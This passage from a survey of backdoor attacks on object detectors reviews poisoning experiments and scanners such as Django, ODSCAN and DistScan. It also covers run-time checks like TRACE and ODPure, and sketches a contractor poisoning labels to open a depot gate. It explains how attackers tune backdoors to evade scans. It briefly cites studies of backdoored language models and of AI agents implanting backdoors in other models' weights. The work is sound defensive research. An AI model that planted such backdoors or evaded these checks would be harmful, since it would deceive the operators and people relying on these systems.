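| YOLOv3 | 40 | 35.0–52.2 | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10m | 0 | not given | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10m | 20 | 5.2–10.0 | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10m | 30 | 17.3–39.4 | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10m | 40 | 37.1–49.5 | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack needed a large share of poisoned data and still did not work well. At a poisoning rate of 30%, its success rate against YOLOv3 never exceeded 28.9%, compared with the 75.7% that Chan and colleagues had reported on VOC 2007. At 40%, the success rate rose to about half at best, but F1 on clean images fell by 18 to 32 points, which a customer would very likely notice.

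Even these success rates probably overstate the backdoor's effect. The detectors also reported many unmarked objects as trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that for marked ones. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled data caused most of the errors and that the patch contributed little. A detector that had not learned the trigger would behave this way. When 40% of the tanks in its training data are labelled "truck", it gives any tank a probability of about 40% for "truck", so a small disturbance can change the predicted label.

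The size of the dataset may explain much of this. A 40% poisoning rate in MilCivVeh means fewer than 600 poisoned images. The T-shirt attack by Ma and colleagues used a similar number and nearly always worked on YOLOv4. But their detector also trained on more than 13,000 clean images, which gave it far more evidence that the shirt made the difference. The two attacks have different aims and triggers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

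The TNO test also provides little evidence about Faster R-CNN, which it did not include. Liezenga and colleagues imagine an enemy attaching a patch to a tank, but they tested a patch in the corner of the image. A patch on the tank would be closer to the regional attack, which was the stronger of the two against Faster R-CNN in the original study. The researchers call for larger and more realistic datasets, since MilCivVeh consists mostly of ground-level photographs with large objects, while many military systems capture images from the air.

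### Finding the poisoned images

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a tool to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs ordinary scenes well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar pattern such as a patch.

AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over every 25-by-25-pixel window and keeps the highest average. It flags the image if this value is unusually high compared with the errors on a small set of clean images. The autoencoder was trained only on COCO, and 99 clean images from MilCivVeh were enough for the comparison, so a defender would have to check only a small sample by hand.

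The team measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With a patch of 25 pixels at random positions, AutoDetect scored 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on VOC 2007 and 0.941 on MilCivVeh. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 on COCO. Methods for spotting defects in factory products did little better than guessing.

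AutoDetect performs poorly on small patches. On COCO, its score fell to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one. Smaller windows raised the score to 0.831 for the 15-pixel patch but only to 0.632 for the 10-pixel one, and a defender would not know the patch size in advance. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a detector effectively, yet in their own attack on YOLOv10m, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate at 30% poisoning. A picture of a banana was also harder to detect than a chessboard, whose sharp contrasts are rare in ordinary scenes.

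Half of the test images were poisoned, which makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. If a dataset of 10,000 images contained 100 poisoned ones, and the tool caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Checking 590 images by hand is still much less work than checking 10,000, but deleting everything flagged would mostly remove clean images. Liezenga and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on the remaining images would be free of the backdoor.

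### A dishonest labelling contractor

A labelling contractor can write false annotations but may not be able to change the images. To link a sticker to a false class, a dishonest employee of the contractor needs training images that show the sticker. If the contractor returns its own copies of the images, the employee can paste the sticker into them. A customer can prevent this by accepting only the annotation file and training on the original images. The employee would then have to use an object that already appears in the images as the trigger, or have an accomplice carry the sticker past the camera while the customer is collecting data.

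Checking a small random sample of the annotations can reveal false ones. If 1% of the annotations are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 5% are false, 60 are enough for the same chance. A reviewer might dismiss a single false label as an ordinary mistake, so it makes sense to look for a pattern, such as several errors that mislabel the same class as another and involve the same unusual object.

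### Outsourced training and downloaded weights

The TNO result is much less reassuring if the attacker trains the detector. Having to poison a large share of the data hinders an attacker only if someone can inspect the data or if accuracy drops. A malicious trainer can withhold the poisoned images and deliver only the weights, and Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half of the training images for BadDet+ with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. Liezenga and colleagues note that finding a good patch size and poisoning rate takes trial and error, which they presume an outside attacker could not carry out. A trainer can train several versions, test them all and deliver the one that looks most normal.

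The customer usually has to rely on an acceptance test with its own images, which a backdoor is designed to pass. Training the detector under supervision on the customer's own machines removes the opportunity to plant a backdoor. However, Liu and colleagues attribute outsourcing to the cost of computing, so this also removes much of the reason to outsource.

Downloaded weights probably give attackers the most opportunity to plant a backdoor. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said that they used no such models. The attacker has to publish a model that people want or replace one that they already trust. Hashes and signatures can reveal a replacement, but not a backdoor added by the original publisher. Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken the backdoor, but not reliably.

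A scan for malicious code does not help either, because the backdoor is in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat these routes as a current threat to coding agents, warning that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead the agents to run an attacker's code. A detector, by contrast, only returns boxes, so the harm it can do depends on the people and programs that act on them.

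Attackers may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in an AI agent, and reports that advanced agents can spot such edits. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues had AI agents implant backdoors in vision-language models by editing the models' weights directly, for less than $30 per model. If the method also works on object detectors, anyone who can change a weights file could plant a backdoor without the original training data or much computing power.

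An insider or intruder at the site where the detector runs could plant a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on image models that flip individual bits of the weights in a computer's memory, and some of these attacks need only one flipped bit. A hash check at download would not detect such a change, so the operator would have to keep checking the weights and protect the hardware while the system is running.

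### From a false label to an open gate

Suppose a depot has a gate that opens automatically for the depot's own tractors. A camera films the lane in front of the gate, and a Faster R-CNN distinguishes tractors from vans, cars and people. All the figures for the depot are invented.

Suppose a depot sends 10,000 images to a labelling contractor. An employee there pastes a blue square onto the vans in 500 of them and labels those vans "tractor". The depot trains its detector on the returned images. The detector does well on a test with clean images, so the depot puts it into service.

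Later, an accomplice drives up in a van with a blue square on the front. The RPN proposes the van as it would any other vehicle. The head then outputs two detections for it, a tractor with confidence 0.93 and a van with confidence 0.70. The gate program checks only for a tractor with confidence above 0.8, so it opens the gate.

If the gate had opened only when the detector reported a tractor and no other vehicle, the remaining "van" label would have kept it shut. On real traffic signs, as described earlier, relabelling alone almost never removed the correct label, while controlling the training usually did. Vans may behave differently from signs, but this stricter rule would probably stop the contractor's employee more often than a malicious trainer.

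Tracking a vehicle over several frames could help expose the attack. If the square is a tenth as wide as the van, it is only 4 pixels wide when the van is 40 pixels wide in the image, so the detector may report a van at first and a tractor only when the vehicle gets closer. A tracking program could refuse entry to any vehicle whose class changes on the way to the gate. Taking a majority vote over the last second would be much less useful, because the square is large in all of those frames.

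A radio tag on each tractor, a number-plate reader or a scale in the road would give the gate program a way to check the detector's output. A second camera running the same detector is a weaker safeguard because it helps only when the square is out of its view. A different detector trained on the same false annotations might well have learned the same backdoor.

A guard who looks at the image before the gate opens would see at once that the vehicle is a van. But if guards look only when an alarm sounds, they would not see the image, because the system has recorded an ordinary tractor. Skylight has the same problem, since people can inspect its detections but not the vessels the model missed.

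### Has it ever happened?

There appears to be no public report of a backdoor in a deployed object detector. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of data poisoning in industry but do not connect these cases with detectors. The cases also may not have involved backdoors, since poisoning includes attacks that only make a model less accurate.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. An operator who saw a backdoor work might think it was an ordinary error, and a military operator who recognised the backdoor would have good reasons to keep it secret.

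But attackers may often prefer a simpler method. Grosse and colleagues expect attacks only where the benefit exceeds the cost, and to get through a single gate, stealing a pass is probably easier than poisoning a detector. A backdoor is more attractive if the same weights will run at many sites, or if the attacker needs the system to keep working normally for everyone else.

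## Can a backdoored detector be recognised before it is deployed?

A customer can scan a detector for a backdoor before using it, even without the training data. Most scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. Others look for traces of the backdoor in the weights or in the detector's predictions on clean images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for a small patch that makes a suspect model misbehave. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Django* (2023), give the usual form. The scanner adds a candidate patch to a clean image x:

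x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here p contains the patch's colours, and the mask m sets how visible the patch is at each pixel. The attacker used the same kind of formula to add the trigger, but the scanner doesn't know m or p. It looks for the values that minimise

(average over clean images of L(f(x′), c)) + β · (sum of m over all pixels)

where f is the suspect model, c is the suspected target class and L is the classification loss. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in c, the second falls as the patch shrinks, and β sets the balance between them. The model's weights stay fixed. An optimiser works out how each pixel of the patch affects the total, changes the patch slightly and repeats.

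The main clue is the size of the patch needed to make the model report a given class. A large enough picture of a bus will make almost any model report a bus, but a tiny patch should do so only if training has created a shortcut. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers, therefore searches for a patch for each class and checks whether one class needs an unusually small one.

A classifier gives one answer per image, so it is clear which output the scanner should try to change. Detectors have far more outputs. SSD, a one-stage detector used in many of these tests, produces 8,732 boxes for a 300 by 300 pixel image, while a COCO photograph contains about eight objects. The scanner has to find which boxes the trigger affects, which class it changes into which other class, and where in the image the trigger must be.

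*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an image of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. If a trigger in any box could affect any other box, a scanner would have to consider every pair of boxes for every target class. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes the search harder because it either keeps a box or deletes it, so a small change to the trigger usually leaves the final output the same and gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Scanners therefore work on the predictions before NMS.

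Simply adapting a backdoor scanner built for classifiers does not work. When Cheng and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to Faster R-CNNs trained on COCO, it took an average of 167 hours per model. Half of the models had a backdoor, and the scanner classified only 57% of all the models correctly.

### The TrojAI detectors

Testing a scanner requires many detectors, each known to be either clean or backdoored. The main source is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers the programme from its announcement in 2019 to its end. Research teams developed scanners on published models, then submitted the scanners for testing on models the teams had not seen. Two of the programme's rounds used object detectors.

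Round 10, in 2022, used SSDs and Faster R-CNNs trained on COCO, with backdoors that made objects disappear or change class. Round 13, in 2023, was harder. NIST, the US standards agency that ran the tests, lists 128 models for development, 192 for testing and another 192 held back in *object-detection-feb2023*. They include SSDs, Faster R-CNNs and DETRs. Some detect invented traffic signs pasted into street scenes, and others detect objects in aerial photographs from the DOTA dataset. This round added backdoors that create an object or move a box sideways, up or down.

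Some triggers in round 13 work only if they have the right colour, texture, shape or position. The round also includes triggers that have no effect, some of them in clean models. A scanner therefore can't treat every unusual pattern as a backdoor.

The backdoors in the two TrojAI rounds are subtler than those in Chan and colleagues' main experiments, which poisoned up to 30% of the images. Shen and colleagues report that the rounds used poisoning rates of 0.1% to 8% and triggers 1 to 22 pixels wide. But the triggers are digital patches, so the results provide little evidence about triggers such as a T-shirt or a pattern spread across the whole image.

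### Finding the boxes that matter

*Django* was the first trigger inversion method designed for detectors. The defender needs the detector's weights and ten clean images per class. Shen and colleagues first tried the obvious adaptation, searching for a patch that changes every box around an object, but found that the loss was then a poor indicator of whether the patch worked.

In one backdoored detector, 84 boxes surrounded the marked object, but the real trigger changed only about ten of them. For the rest, the probability of the target class rose by no more than about one in ten billion. In a simplified example, if all 84 boxes start with a target-class probability of 10⁻¹⁰, each has a loss of 23. If the real trigger then reduces the loss of ten boxes to 0.1, the attack succeeds, but the average loss falls only to about 20.

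Disappearance attacks cause the opposite problem, because most boxes around an object already count as background. When Shen and colleagues scanned a Faster R-CNN, the average loss fell below 0.1 even though the candidate patch had not hidden any objects.

Their solution is to weight the boxes. The loss for box k becomes

−IoU(k) · w(p) · log p

where p is the box's current probability for the target class, IoU(k) is its overlap with the real object, and w is a bell curve (a Gaussian). The peak of the curve marks the boxes that matter most at that moment. Suppose the peak is at 0.5 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2. A box with p = 0.5 then gets about 20 times the weight of a box with p = 0.01, which the trigger may never affect, and about 13 times the weight of a box with p = 0.95, which has already changed. The optimiser adjusts the position and width of the curve along with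 the patch. At first the curve is so wide that all boxes get similar weights, and it narrows as some of them begin to respond.

*Django* reduces the number of class pairs to scan by using a side effect of poisoning. Even without the trigger, a backdoored detector tends to score the target class slightly higher on objects of the victim class. The scanner runs clean images through the detector and keeps only the pairs whose second class is often among a box's five highest-scoring classes. For COCO, this cuts the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93. The scanner had to keep about 200 pairs to reliably include the true one for Faster R-CNN, but fewer than 100 for SSD and DETR. Shen and colleagues suggest that two-stage training weakens the backdoor's signal.

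*Django* was tested on 168 TrojAI models, 68 of them backdoored. Only the traffic sign and aerial photograph sets included Faster R-CNNs. On the traffic signs, the precision and recall are consistent with the scanner finding six of eight backdoored Faster R-CNNs and wrongly flagging one clean one. On the aerial photographs, they are consistent with it finding all four and again wrongly flagging one clean one. With so few models, a single different verdict would change these rates considerably. ABS, another scanner adapted from image classifiers, had the same precision and recall on the aerial Faster R-CNNs and was faster.

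### Narrowing the search

*ODSCAN*, which shares several authors with *Django*, covers more kinds of backdoor and takes less time. It treats every kind as misclassification. If a trigger seems to move a box, for example, the detector has classified the original box as background and a nearby background box as the object. The scanner therefore doesn't need to consider every possible new position, because one of the detector's thousands of boxes is usually close enough.

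The scan has four steps:

1. It puts random patches on or near objects in clean images and records which other classes gain the highest scores. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target class.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch against all relevant boxes for a short time. It then weights each box by its confidence in the target class, so that the boxes that respond dominate the search.
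3. It restricts the patch to a simple polygon whose corners the optimiser can move. This helps with backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger and not to similar patterns.
4. It flags the detector if the finished patch works on at least 60% of the images with an average confidence of at least 0.8.

The confidence requirement is needed because clean detectors have weaknesses too. Cheng and colleagues found patches that fooled clean detectors more than half the time, but usually with lower confidence than a real trigger. In a test with 12 clean and 12 backdoored models, dropping this requirement raised the number of false alarms from one to four. Without the polygon restriction, the scanner found six of the backdoored models instead of 11. Without the first step, each scan took about 20 times as long.

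The scanner relies on the trigger being near the object it affects. Cheng and colleagues argue that triggers that work only at a distance would be rare, and that triggers that work far away also work close up.

The table compares the two methods on Faster R-CNN. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate backdoored detectors from clean ones.

| Training images | *Django*, AUROC | *Django*, minutes per model | *ODSCAN*, AUROC | *ODSCAN*, minutes per model |
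|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.875 | 35 | 0.896 | 13 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.916 | 24 | 0.938 | 10 |
| COCO | not tested | not tested | 1.000 | 7 |

The two papers used different selections of TrojAI models, so the small differences in AUROC mean little. The difference in speed matters more, because NIST allowed only ten minutes per model in round 13.

*ODSCAN*'s accuracy on Faster R-CNN was 89.3% for the signs, 93.3% for the aerial photographs and 100% for COCO. These rates correspond to 115 models, with 54 of 55 backdoored detectors identified and three of 60 clean ones wrongly flagged. Accuracy across all architectures was 94.7%, on a total of 265 models inferred from the reported rates. The paper gives the number of models in all its experiments as 694 in the abstract but 594 in the introduction.

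Cheng and colleagues chose the thresholds of 60% and 0.8 using TrojAI's published training models, so the accuracy on such models may be slightly inflated. Results on unseen models are a better test, and they were similar. *ODSCAN* had an AUROC of 0.951 in round 10, second to a score of 0.963, and 0.926 in round 13, where the best rival reached 0.763. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the round 10 winner combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on other models, but Reese and colleagues identify it as a customised version of *ODSCAN* from the same group.

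### Learning from the weights of other models

A faster approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models and apply it to the suspect one. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, compressed the weights of each detector's last 30 layers into a few features. Their classifier, trained on 144 models from round 10, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on another 144. The method requires no images or assumptions about the trigger.

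Weight analysis needs a large collection of labelled models similar to the suspect one. The round 10 models all had the same training dataset and one of two architectures. In the more varied round 13, the best AUROC from weight analysis was 0.694, according to Cheng and colleagues. A customer with an unusual detector would rarely have enough similar models to learn from.

### Counting predictions before NMS

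In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed DistScan, which relies on the deviation described earlier rather than searching for a trigger. Even on clean images, the mix of classes that a backdoored detector predicts before NMS differs from the mix in its training data.

The defender needs the predictions before NMS, the number of training objects in each class and a small set of clean images, but not the weights. For Faster R-CNN, these images are ten single-object crops per class, because the detection head learns from cropped regions rather than whole scenes. The method counts every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005 and converts the counts into shares.

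It then measures the distance between the predicted shares P and the training shares R by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ · Σ P · ln(P / M) + ½ · Σ R · ln(R / M)

where M is the average of P and R and each sum runs over all classes. D is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose the training objects are 60% people, 30% cars and 10% dogs. A detector that predicts 58%, 31% and 11% has a divergence of about 0.0002. One that predicts 45%, 30% and 25% has a divergence of about 0.022, roughly 90 times as much. The method flags a detector whose divergence exceeds a set threshold.

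Wang and colleagues tested 288 models, half of them Faster R-CNNs, with three attacks that affect the whole scene. These were the global misclassification attack from *BadDet* and the two attacks from *Detector Collapse*, SPONGE (which floods the scene with false objects) and BLINDING (which hides everything). They compared DistScan with *ODSCAN* and with module inconsistency analysis, Zhang and Liang's comparison of the scores from the two stages. Each row below covers 18 clean and 18 backdoored Faster R-CNNs, and the figures are the percentages of correct verdicts:

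| Attack and dataset | DistScan | Module inconsistency | *ODSCAN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE, VOC | 97.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| SPONGE, COCO | 91.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100 | 88.9 | 50.0 |
| BLINDING, COCO | 94.4 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 91.7 | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 100 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

*ODSCAN* scored 50% throughout because it classified every detector as clean. This is understandable for SPONGE and BLINDING, which do not turn one particular class into another. The result for global misclassification is harder to explain, because Cheng and colleagues had tested it against the same attack on ten clean and ten backdoored Faster R-CNNs, and it classified all twenty correctly. Their detectors recognised synthetic traffic signs, so the images and triggers were different.

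The two groups may also have run the scanner differently. Wang and colleagues write that the scanner tries only patches of a single colour, so it cannot reconstruct a chessboard. But the method in *ODSCAN* optimises the whole pattern. In one test on SSD it reproduced a picture of a traffic sign, although Cheng and colleagues had supplied the target class. The 50% for this attack is therefore weak evidence against trigger inversion.

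Module inconsistency analysis got only 50% on SPONGE, but its scores separated backdoored detectors from clean ones perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.00 because every backdoored detector had a lower inconsistency score than every clean one, the opposite of what Zhang and Liang expected. A test that also flagged unusually low scores could have caught SPONGE, though a defender would have had to know beforehand that low scores were suspicious.

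DistScan's results depend heavily on its settings. Its average accuracy on Faster R-CNN fell to between 68% and 78% when it used whole images instead of crops. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001, still with crops, lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6% on COCO. Accuracy was 50% without a cut-off, because the head in Faster R-CNN scores every proposal for every class and all the counts become equal. Wang and colleagues also set each method's detection threshold to the value that worked best on the test models. DistScan's AUROC, which does not depend on that threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00 on Faster R-CNN.

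They then trained another 360 models on VOC to cover more architectures and *BadDet*'s other attacks, including regional misclassification. DistScan's average AUROC fell to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis and 0.58 for *ODSCAN*. Regional misclassification raised the share of predictions for the target class, and disappearance lowered it. Attacks on single objects therefore also change the distribution of predictions, but this change seems harder to detect than the one caused by attacks on the whole scene.

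### When the attacker knows the scan

An attacker who controls training can design the backdoor to evade the scanner. Shen and colleagues tested this by training SSD to give marked objects a low confidence for the target class. *Django* still found the backdoor when the attacker aimed for a confidence of 0.8 or 0.6, but missed it at 0.51.

Cheng and colleagues ran the same test and concluded that *ODSCAN* withstands it, but with its standard settings the scanner would have passed all three backdoored detectors as clean. The reconstructed patches worked on every image, but their average confidence was only 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50 for the three levels, below the scanner's threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold would catch these detectors but produce more false alarms, since Cheng and colleagues found that patches on clean detectors can also reach a confidence of about 0.8.

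This evasion makes the backdoor less reliable when the operator sets a high confidence threshold. In *Django*'s test, the backdoor with a target confidence of 0.51 always worked if the operator accepted detections with a confidence of 0.1, but it worked in 57% of cases at a threshold of 0.6 and in only 4% at 0.8. Ignoring detections below 0.8 therefore makes it hard for an attacker to evade the scan and still pass the threshold, though it also discards some real objects.

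An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. Trigger inversion works partly because backdoors tolerate imperfect triggers. A patch that resembles the trigger already has some effect, so the optimiser can improve it step by step. In work on image classifiers, Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that reduces this tolerance and so evades gradient-based inversion. An attacker probably could not reduce it as far for a trigger filmed by a camera, because light, distance and angle change how the trigger looks in every frame, and a backdoor with no tolerance would rarely respond.

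Trigger inversion does not search for every kind of trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, whereas *AnywhereDoor* uses a faint pattern that covers the whole image and changes with the desired effect. Backdoors that respond to a combination of ordinary objects can still be detected. Cheng and colleagues trained ten Faster R-CNNs in which two objects appearing together caused a misclassification, and *ODSCAN* detected nine by finding patches that resembled one of the two objects.

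If the customer gets the class counts from the supplier, a dishonest supplier could fool DistScan by running the backdoored detector, seeing which classes it predicts too often and reporting training counts to match. Customers can prevent this by counting the objects themselves if the dataset is public. A supplier who controls training could also add a penalty that keeps the predicted class shares close to the true ones. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues do not test DistScan against an attacker who knows the method.

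An attacker may be able to evade a scan without any special technique, by training several backdoored detectors, scanning them all and delivering one that passes. Shen and colleagues published *Django*'s code, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists the once-secret test models of round 13 as available. If a scan catches 95% of backdoors and the results are independent, an attacker who trains 20 detectors has a 64% chance of getting at least one that the scan misses. A customer can make this harder by using several different scans and keeping the choice of scans, images and thresholds secret.

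How much a clean verdict lowers the chance of a backdoor therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose that 1% of the detectors on offer have a backdoor, and that a scan catches 95% of these and passes 94% of the clean ones, roughly the rates *ODSCAN* achieved on the TrojAI models. After a clean verdict, the chance of a backdoor is only 0.05%. If attackers have adapted and the scan catches only 40% of their backdoors, the chance is still 0.6%, not much lower than before the scan. If the attacker has already checked that the detector passes this exact scan, a clean verdict is no evidence that the detector is free of that attacker's backdoor.

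## Can triggered images be caught in operation, and can the backdoor be removed?

A customer who doubts a detector may still have to use it, perhaps because a scan was inconclusive or no replacement exists. The customer can check each image while the system runs, or retrain the detector to try to remove the backdoor. Unlike trigger inversion, a run-time check doesn't require guessing what the trigger looks like, because the trigger is in the image whenever the backdoor is active. However, the check takes time on every frame.

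### Detector Cleanse: blending in other objects

Chan and colleagues published Detector Cleanse, the first check for triggered images in operation, alongside their attacks in 2022. It blends parts of other images into the input and measures how much the detector's confidence in a label changes. Adding part of a dog to a picture of a car should normally lower confidence in the label "car", but it should hardly affect a label caused by a chessboard trigger.

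The defender collects 100 crops of clean objects, which can come from a different dataset. For each box in the detector's output, the program blends each crop into part of the box, runs the detector again and calculates the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −(sum over classes of p · ln p)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probabilities even out. The program averages it over the 100 blends and flags the image if the average for any box lies outside the range from m − Δ to m + Δ. Chan and colleagues estimated m, the typical entropy, from clean boxes and used 0.51. With Δ = 0.35, the accepted range is 0.16 to 0.86. Some invented figures for three classes show how the rule works:

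| Box after blending | Car, person, background | Entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked car | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.61 | passes |
| Marked car, misclassified as a person | 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.11 | flagged |
| Marked person, partly hidden | 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.95 | flagged |

The upper limit is there for disappearance attacks, in which the trigger weakens the correct class without putting another object in its place.

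Chan and colleagues tested the method with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images from VOC 2007. With Δ = 0.35, the results were, in per cent:

| Attack | Accuracy | Poisoned images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 91.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Regional misclassification | 90.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Disappearance | 88.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 |

The three figures in each row add to 100%. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, this is possible only if the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. If so, the check missed 75 of the 500 images with regional misclassification, or 15%, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the clean images. Chan and colleagues define the rates as shares of the poisoned and clean images separately, but by that definition the accuracy for regional misclassification should be 95.1%.

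A narrower range catches more triggers but causes more false alarms. With Δ = 0.25, the miss rate for regional misclassification fell to 4.9%, but the false alarm rate rose to 10.1%. Even at the lower rate of 2.3%, checking one camera frame per second would produce about 80 false alarms an hour, although many would come from the same scene.

The method can test only boxes that the detector outputs. If a disappearance attack leaves a low-confidence "person" box, its entropy can reveal the trigger. If the attack removes the box entirely, the method has nothing to blend and cannot test for the trigger there.

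### TRACE: changing the background and the foreground

Detector Cleanse performed much worse in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with an average AUROC of 0.633 over seven attacks on Faster R-CNN and COCO. Zhang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description because no official code was public, and their Faster R-CNN had a different backbone, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

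They also object that Detector Cleanse assumes complete knowledge of the attack and applies different criteria to different attacks. The objection seems unfair, because Chan and colleagues use one range for all four attacks, and *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”* describes the rebuilt version in the same way.

The detection method TRACE needs only the detector's output and consists of two tests. The first detects false objects. Detectors use the surroundings to recognise an object, so their confidence in a real car changes when the background does. Their confidence in a trigger changes much less, because the trigger appeared in many different scenes during training. TRACE faintly blends 30 background pictures into the image, one at a time (at an opacity of 0.15 in one of the paper's examples), and calculates the variance of each object's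 confidence across the resulting images.

Suppose a real person gets confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 on four backgrounds, a variance of 0.05. A trigger reported as a person might get 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96, a variance of 0.00005. The program uses the lowest variance in the image, because one suspicious object is enough to flag it.

Some real objects, such as stop signs, are just as stable, because they all look alike and detectors recognise them with high confidence almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two are similar enough. In a traffic system, an attacker might be able to exploit this exception by choosing a trigger that resembles the reference picture of the target class. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing such a trigger.

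The second test looks for missing objects by pasting small stop signs at random places in the image and repeating this 50 times. In a clean image, the detector finds the pasted sign nearly everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger, the detector finds the sign again, and the hidden object may reappear. TRACE treats large changes of this kind as evidence of a trigger. It combines the two tests into one score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

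The AUROC on Faster R-CNN and COCO was:

| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.770 | 0.591 |
| Disappearance, Chan and colleagues | 0.856 | 0.606 |
| Disappearance, boxes of zero size | 0.842 | 0.655 |
| BLINDING, which hides every object | 0.944 | 0.745 |
| Disappearance set off by a combination of ordinary objects | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| Average of all seven attacks | 0.849 | 0.633 |

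TRACE is clearly better, but an AUROC of 0.849 means that a random clean image still scores as more suspicious than a random poisoned one about 15% of the time. The backdoor triggered by a combination of ordinary objects was the hardest to detect, because its triggers are real objects and behave like them when the background changes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and controls training. The attacker adds a term to the loss that penalises any difference between marked and clean images in the two tests. They conclude that the attack fails because evading TRACE weakens the backdoor. Their figures for disappearance suggest otherwise:

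| Weight of the extra term | AUROC of TRACE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.851 | 89.3% |
| 0.00005 | 0.794 | 84.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.576 | 75.2% |
| 0.0005 | 0.594 | 58.3% |

At a weight of 0.0001, the attack's success rate fell by 14 points and TRACE did little better than guessing, a trade-off many attackers would accept. Evasion lowered the success rate more for regional misclassification, from 94.7% to 68.1%, as the AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.614.

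The other obstacle is time, because TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per image, with 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs. A Faster R-CNN took 77 milliseconds per COCO image in the *Detector Collapse* tests, and at that speed 80 runs would take about six seconds without parallel processing. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, describe running both tests on every input as computationally prohibitive.

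### ODPure: cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

Both of these checks end with a warning, and the operator then has to do without the image. *ODPure*, from September 2026, tries to recover the correct detections. It works in three steps:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, each at three strengths.
2. A diffusion model, trained to restore damaged photographs, repairs each copy. The idea is that it restores real objects, which resemble its training images, but not a trigger that the damage has broken up.
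3. The detector processes all 45 copies, and the program keeps the objects that enough copies agree on.

To measure agreement, the program calculates a distance between each pair of boxes of the same class, equal to 1 minus their IoU plus a smaller term for the gap between their centres. Boxes count as neighbours if this distance is within 0.5. In a 1000-by-600-pixel image, two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are neighbours if their centres are 20 pixels apart (a distance of about 0.35), but not if they are 50 pixels apart (about 0.70). The program keeps only groups of roughly ten or more neighbouring boxes and outputs the most confident box from each.

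A detection is kept if it appears in about ten of the 45 copies, which is far from a majority. This low threshold helps against disappearance, since a hidden person doesn't have to reappear in most copies. It helps less against misclassification, because a false label that persists in ten copies is also kept, even if the other 35 show the correct one.

The table gives the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN before and after cleaning, in per cent. The chessboard was the standard trigger, and the other two were meant to be harder:

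| Attack and dataset | Chessboard | Poké Ball picture | Plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, VOC | 94.6 → 17.4 | 95.1 → 46.0 | 95.2 → 72.6 |
| Misclassification, COCO | 91.9 → 16.3 | 90.9 → 34.9 | 91.1 → 70.9 |
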